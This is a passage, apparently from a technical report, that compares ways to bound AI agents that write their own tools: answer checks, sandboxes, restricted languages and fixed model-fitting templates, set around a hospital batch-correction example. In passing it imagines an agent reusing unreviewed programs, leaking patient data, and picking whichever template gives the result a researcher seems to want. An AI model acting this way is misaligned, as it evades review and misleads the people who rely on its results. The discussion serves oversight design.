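If agents propose many tools, reviewers will want software to reject the worst ones first. In *ToolSmith*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) built such a filter for agents that search the web to answer questions about images. They collected an agent's failures on 9,174 practice questions, grouped those that seemed to need a new tool, and had a language model write a tool for each group. Each tool then had to pass two checks. One searched the code for dangerous operations and ran it once on a dummy input. In the other, a language model read the code and scored it on qualities such as how well it handled unusual inputs.

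When GPT-5 wrote the tools, 264 entered the catalog. They raised average accuracy by 1.0 to 2.2 points on questions similar to the practice questions, and by 1.3 to 3.0 points on ten other question sets. These gains are small, perhaps because the agents could already run code.

When a much smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, wrote the tools, accuracy was 1 to 3 points lower than with no new tools for all three agents on both question sets, even though every tool had passed both checks. In a separate trial, the checks rejected about half of the small model's attempts, but Sun and colleagues still found faulty logic in tools that had passed. They call the comparison between tool-writing models illustrative, and on the smaller set the loss was only two to five questions. Still, the agent's batch correction, which runs and looks reasonable, would probably pass both checks too.

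A check against the right answer is much stronger. Li (2026), in *PreAct*, tested one by switching it on and off. The PreAct agent operates a computer through its screen and, when it completes a task, turns the steps into a small program it can replay later. With the check on, the agent resets the computer, reruns the program, and stores it only if the benchmark's own grading software confirms that the task is done.

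This check matters because some programs finish without doing the job. One filled in a form for a new phone contact and pressed Save, but no contact appeared. The table shows how the number of tasks solved changed when the agent attempted the same tasks again with its stored programs:

| Test set | Change with the check | Change without it |
|---|---|---|
| 15 phone tasks | +1.2 | −1.4 |
| 6 desktop tasks | +0.2 | −2.4 |
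| 12 web tasks | −4.0 | −5.75 |

The check raised the number of completed tasks by about two on each platform. The task sets are small, but the check did better in 13 of the 14 paired runs and tied in the other. For each stored program, the extra run added 162% to the time of the original run on the phone and 217% on the desktop.

On the web tasks, the check rejected about 83% of the programs, which left the agent with almost nothing to replay. Li then let the agent solve a task from scratch whenever the check had rejected its program, and the loss on those tasks shrank from 4.0 to 1.0. So a strict check doesn't have to reduce accuracy much if the agent can still do the work without storing the result.

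A check can also block good work. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) tested fixed rules that block an agent's tool calls when the calls break a policy. On the 18 tasks where a rule blocked a call, the success rate rose from 33.3% to 66.7%. But one candidate rule, about baggage allowances, was wrong in 40 of the 42 cases it blocked. These rules applied to calls to existing tools, but a badly written test for admitting new tools could likewise reject good ones.

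A new assay has no marking software, so PreAct's check would not work until somebody supplied known answers, such as the samples measured in both batches. More generally, *VReAct* (2026) notes that a fixed check will pass any error it does not cover. Without known answers, software can still improve the drafts that reach reviewers. *SkillAxe* (Gautam, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2026) had language models diagnose and revise their own skills without any answers or tests, which closed 47% to 67% of the gap to human-written skills on SkillsBench.

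### Disposable tools only

If the hospital allows disposable tools, the agent writes its batch correction, runs it, and answers within minutes. The system saves the program, data and output in a log and removes the program from the agent's workspace. The agent must not be able to read the log, or it could copy last week's program and reuse it without a review. The same applies to notes the agent keeps between tasks.

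*MuninAI* (2026), a system that research groups can run on their own computers, delivers the figure, the data file and the exact script that ran together. This record is useful because an auditor can rerun the batch correction, see that it subtracts the averages, and work out why the answer was 6.4.

Another researcher who asks the same question may get a program that compares people within batches and returns 10. Neither would know about the other unless somebody compared the logs. However, the faulty program cannot become the hospital's standard method.

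This arrangement makes repeated work slower. PreAct replayed its stored programs on web tasks 8.5 to 13 times as fast as it solved the tasks from scratch. The arrangement may reduce accuracy only a little, at least for routine data analysis. Huang (2026), in *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?*, gave agents machine-written skills for preparing data, extracting it, choosing statistical tests and reporting results. The skills brought no reliable improvement over the task description alone, and skills about irrelevant subjects did about as well. The machine-written skills were unrefined instructions, so a library of tested programs might have helped more.

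A disposable tool can still send patient data to a website while it runs, so this arrangement needs a sandbox as well.

### A restricted language

With a restricted language, designers decide in advance which operations a program may use and what type of data each accepts. The agent writes a program, and a checker tests it against these rules before it runs. If the program breaks a rule, the checker returns an error and the agent tries again. *LACUNA* (2026) applies this to code that a model writes during a task, using the same checks that a compiler applies to code written by people.

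*SPA* (2026) uses a small planning language with steps for reading, extracting, branching, repeating, acting and reporting. A checker can decide without running a plan whether it would leak private data, but only because the language excludes arbitrary computation. The agent could not write a batch correction in such a language unless the designers had supplied one as an operation.

*SpatialClaw* (2026), an agent that answers questions about space and position in images, takes a looser approach. It may write Python, but an analyser rejects code that opens files, uses the network or creates more code while it runs. The agent can therefore do almost any calculation. It could write the batch correction immediately, but the analyser would not stop it from writing an incorrect one.

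Types can catch some mistakes that would otherwise give a plausible answer. SpatialClaw attaches frame numbers to the data it extracts from each image, and stops with an error if a program combines data from different frames. If a laboratory attached sample numbers to its readings in the same way, a program that matched readings to the wrong patients would fail at once. But the program that subtracts batch averages would still run, because it matches readings to the right patients and only its statistical method is wrong.

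*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) uses types to control where data come from. In its example, an agent that compiles a bibliography can use only three special operations, which accept only entries from DBLP, a computer science database. The hospital could similarly accept only readings taken directly from the assay's instrument, so that the agent could not make up missing values.

The researcher gets an answer in minutes if the listed operations include averages and subtraction, but has to wait for the next release if the new assay needs an operation that is missing. If the checker works correctly, an auditor can later establish that no accepted program could have used the network. The auditor may need to read only a few lines to see how the agent made the correction.

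### Limits on reach

A sandbox lets the agent use any method it can program. The hospital copies the assay data into an isolated environment, installs a fixed set of software packages, cuts off the network, and limits computing time. The agent writes and runs its correction there. Only specified outputs may leave, such as one table of averages and one figure, and a person or program checks them first.

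MuninAI can limit an agent to one or two processor cores so that its work doesn't slow down the rest of the group's cluster. Permissions can be limited in the same way. In *Mozi* (2026), a drug discovery system, the component that searches the literature should not be able to start resource-intensive simulations or overwrite experimental data.

The researcher again gets an answer within minutes, plus however long the output check takes. An auditor who has the sandbox's settings can establish which records the program could have read and everything that left the sandbox. That may be enough for a privacy complaint, but the auditor has to read the program to judge whether 6.4 is the right answer.

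The output rules also have to cover the agent's own language model. If the program prints patient records and the orchestrator reads them, the records have left the sandbox, and they have also left the hospital if the orchestrator runs on another company's servers. One solution is to test the code on artificial data with the same columns, then run it on the real data and return only the approved table.

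The main drawback is that the agent cannot download anything. If the assay's manufacturer publishes its own correction package, someone has to review and install it before the agent can use it. Otherwise, the agent has to write a substitute, which may be worse.

### Fixed fitting templates

Batch correction can also be a model-fitting problem. Reviewers could approve a template with this formula:

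reading = baseline + batch shift + disease difference + error

The agent chooses the data and the columns for batch and disease from approved lists, but cannot change the formula. The fitting code finds the baseline, batch shift and disease difference that minimise the squared errors. In the example, it finds a batch shift of 6 and a disease difference of 10, because it estimates both together instead of removing the batch averages first.

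A template can also reject data that cannot answer the question. If every ill person were in batch 2 and every healthy person in batch 1, a batch shift of 6 with a disease difference of 10 would fit the readings as well as a batch shift of 16 with no disease difference, and no method could choose between them from these readings alone. Reviewers can anticipate this problem and require both groups in each batch, but an agent working quickly may overlook it.

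*Biomedical systems biology workflow orchestration and execution with PoSyMed* (2026) describes an agent that works similarly. It searches for a suitable tool, checks that the user's data meet the tool's requirements, and fills in the settings or asks the user for them. DataSHIELD, which fits permitted regressions on health records, is an even closer precedent for the model fitting.

A new assay will not be on the list of approved data. If the template already exists, a reviewer only has to confirm what the assay's columns mean, which might take an hour, so the researcher could have an answer the same day. If it does not, the researcher waits as long as for any other new tool. An auditor can later refit the model from the saved data, get the same three numbers, and know that the agent had no other formula to try.

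However, the formula may be wrong for the assay. If the new reagent raises every reading by 10% instead of adding 6 units, a fixed shift will correct high readings too little and low readings too much. Reviewers could add a second template for that case, but the agent might then try both and report the result the researcher seems to want. Reviewers should also specify how to choose between the templates.

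### How well each arrangement bounds the agent

The table at the end rates the five arrangements and the two extremes against the four ways a design might be bounded, which are by list, reach, subject and process. It rates each arrangement separately, but designers can combine them. For example, the agent could write a disposable correction in a sandbox, give the researcher a provisional answer within minutes, and submit the program for the next release. PreAct's results support this combination, since the agent did best when it could still solve a task after the check had rejected the program for it.

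Only a frozen catalog and scheduled releases keep the list of tools completely fixed, and scheduled releases do so only until the next version. A restricted language fixes the operations, but the agent can combine them into new programs. A fitting template fixes the code but not the numbers fitted to the data.

Every arrangement except disposable tools puts some limit on what the agent can access. A sandbox does so directly, while the others rely on reviewers to approve only tools, operations or templates with suitable access. A restricted language or a template also works only if the agent has no other way to run code.

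No design fully restricts which subjects an agent can work on, because a general language model still plans the work and writes the answer. Templates for fitting models come closest, since they specify what each model may predict. Reviewed tools and laboratory-specific operations help somewhat, but an agent can still write a program about anything in a sandbox full of assay data.

People review every tool before use only when the catalog is frozen or updated in scheduled releases. With disposable tools, they review only the tools the agent keeps, not everything it runs. With a restricted language or a template, they review the parts in advance but not the program or model the agent builds from them. A sandbox alone requires no code review.

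| Arrangement | List | Reach | Subject | Process | When the researcher gets an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen catalog, no interpreter | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Only if a person makes the correction |
| Scheduled releases | Until the next release | Yes | Partly | Yes | Up to a month, if releases are monthly |
| Fixed fitting templates | Code only | Yes | Mostly | Template only | Same day, if the template exists |
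| Restricted language | Operations only | Yes | Partly | Operations only | Minutes, if the operations are enough |
| Limits on reach | No | Yes | No | No | Minutes, plus the output check |
| Disposable tools only | No | No | No | Stored tools only | Minutes |
| Free writing and storing of tools | No | No | No | No | Minutes |
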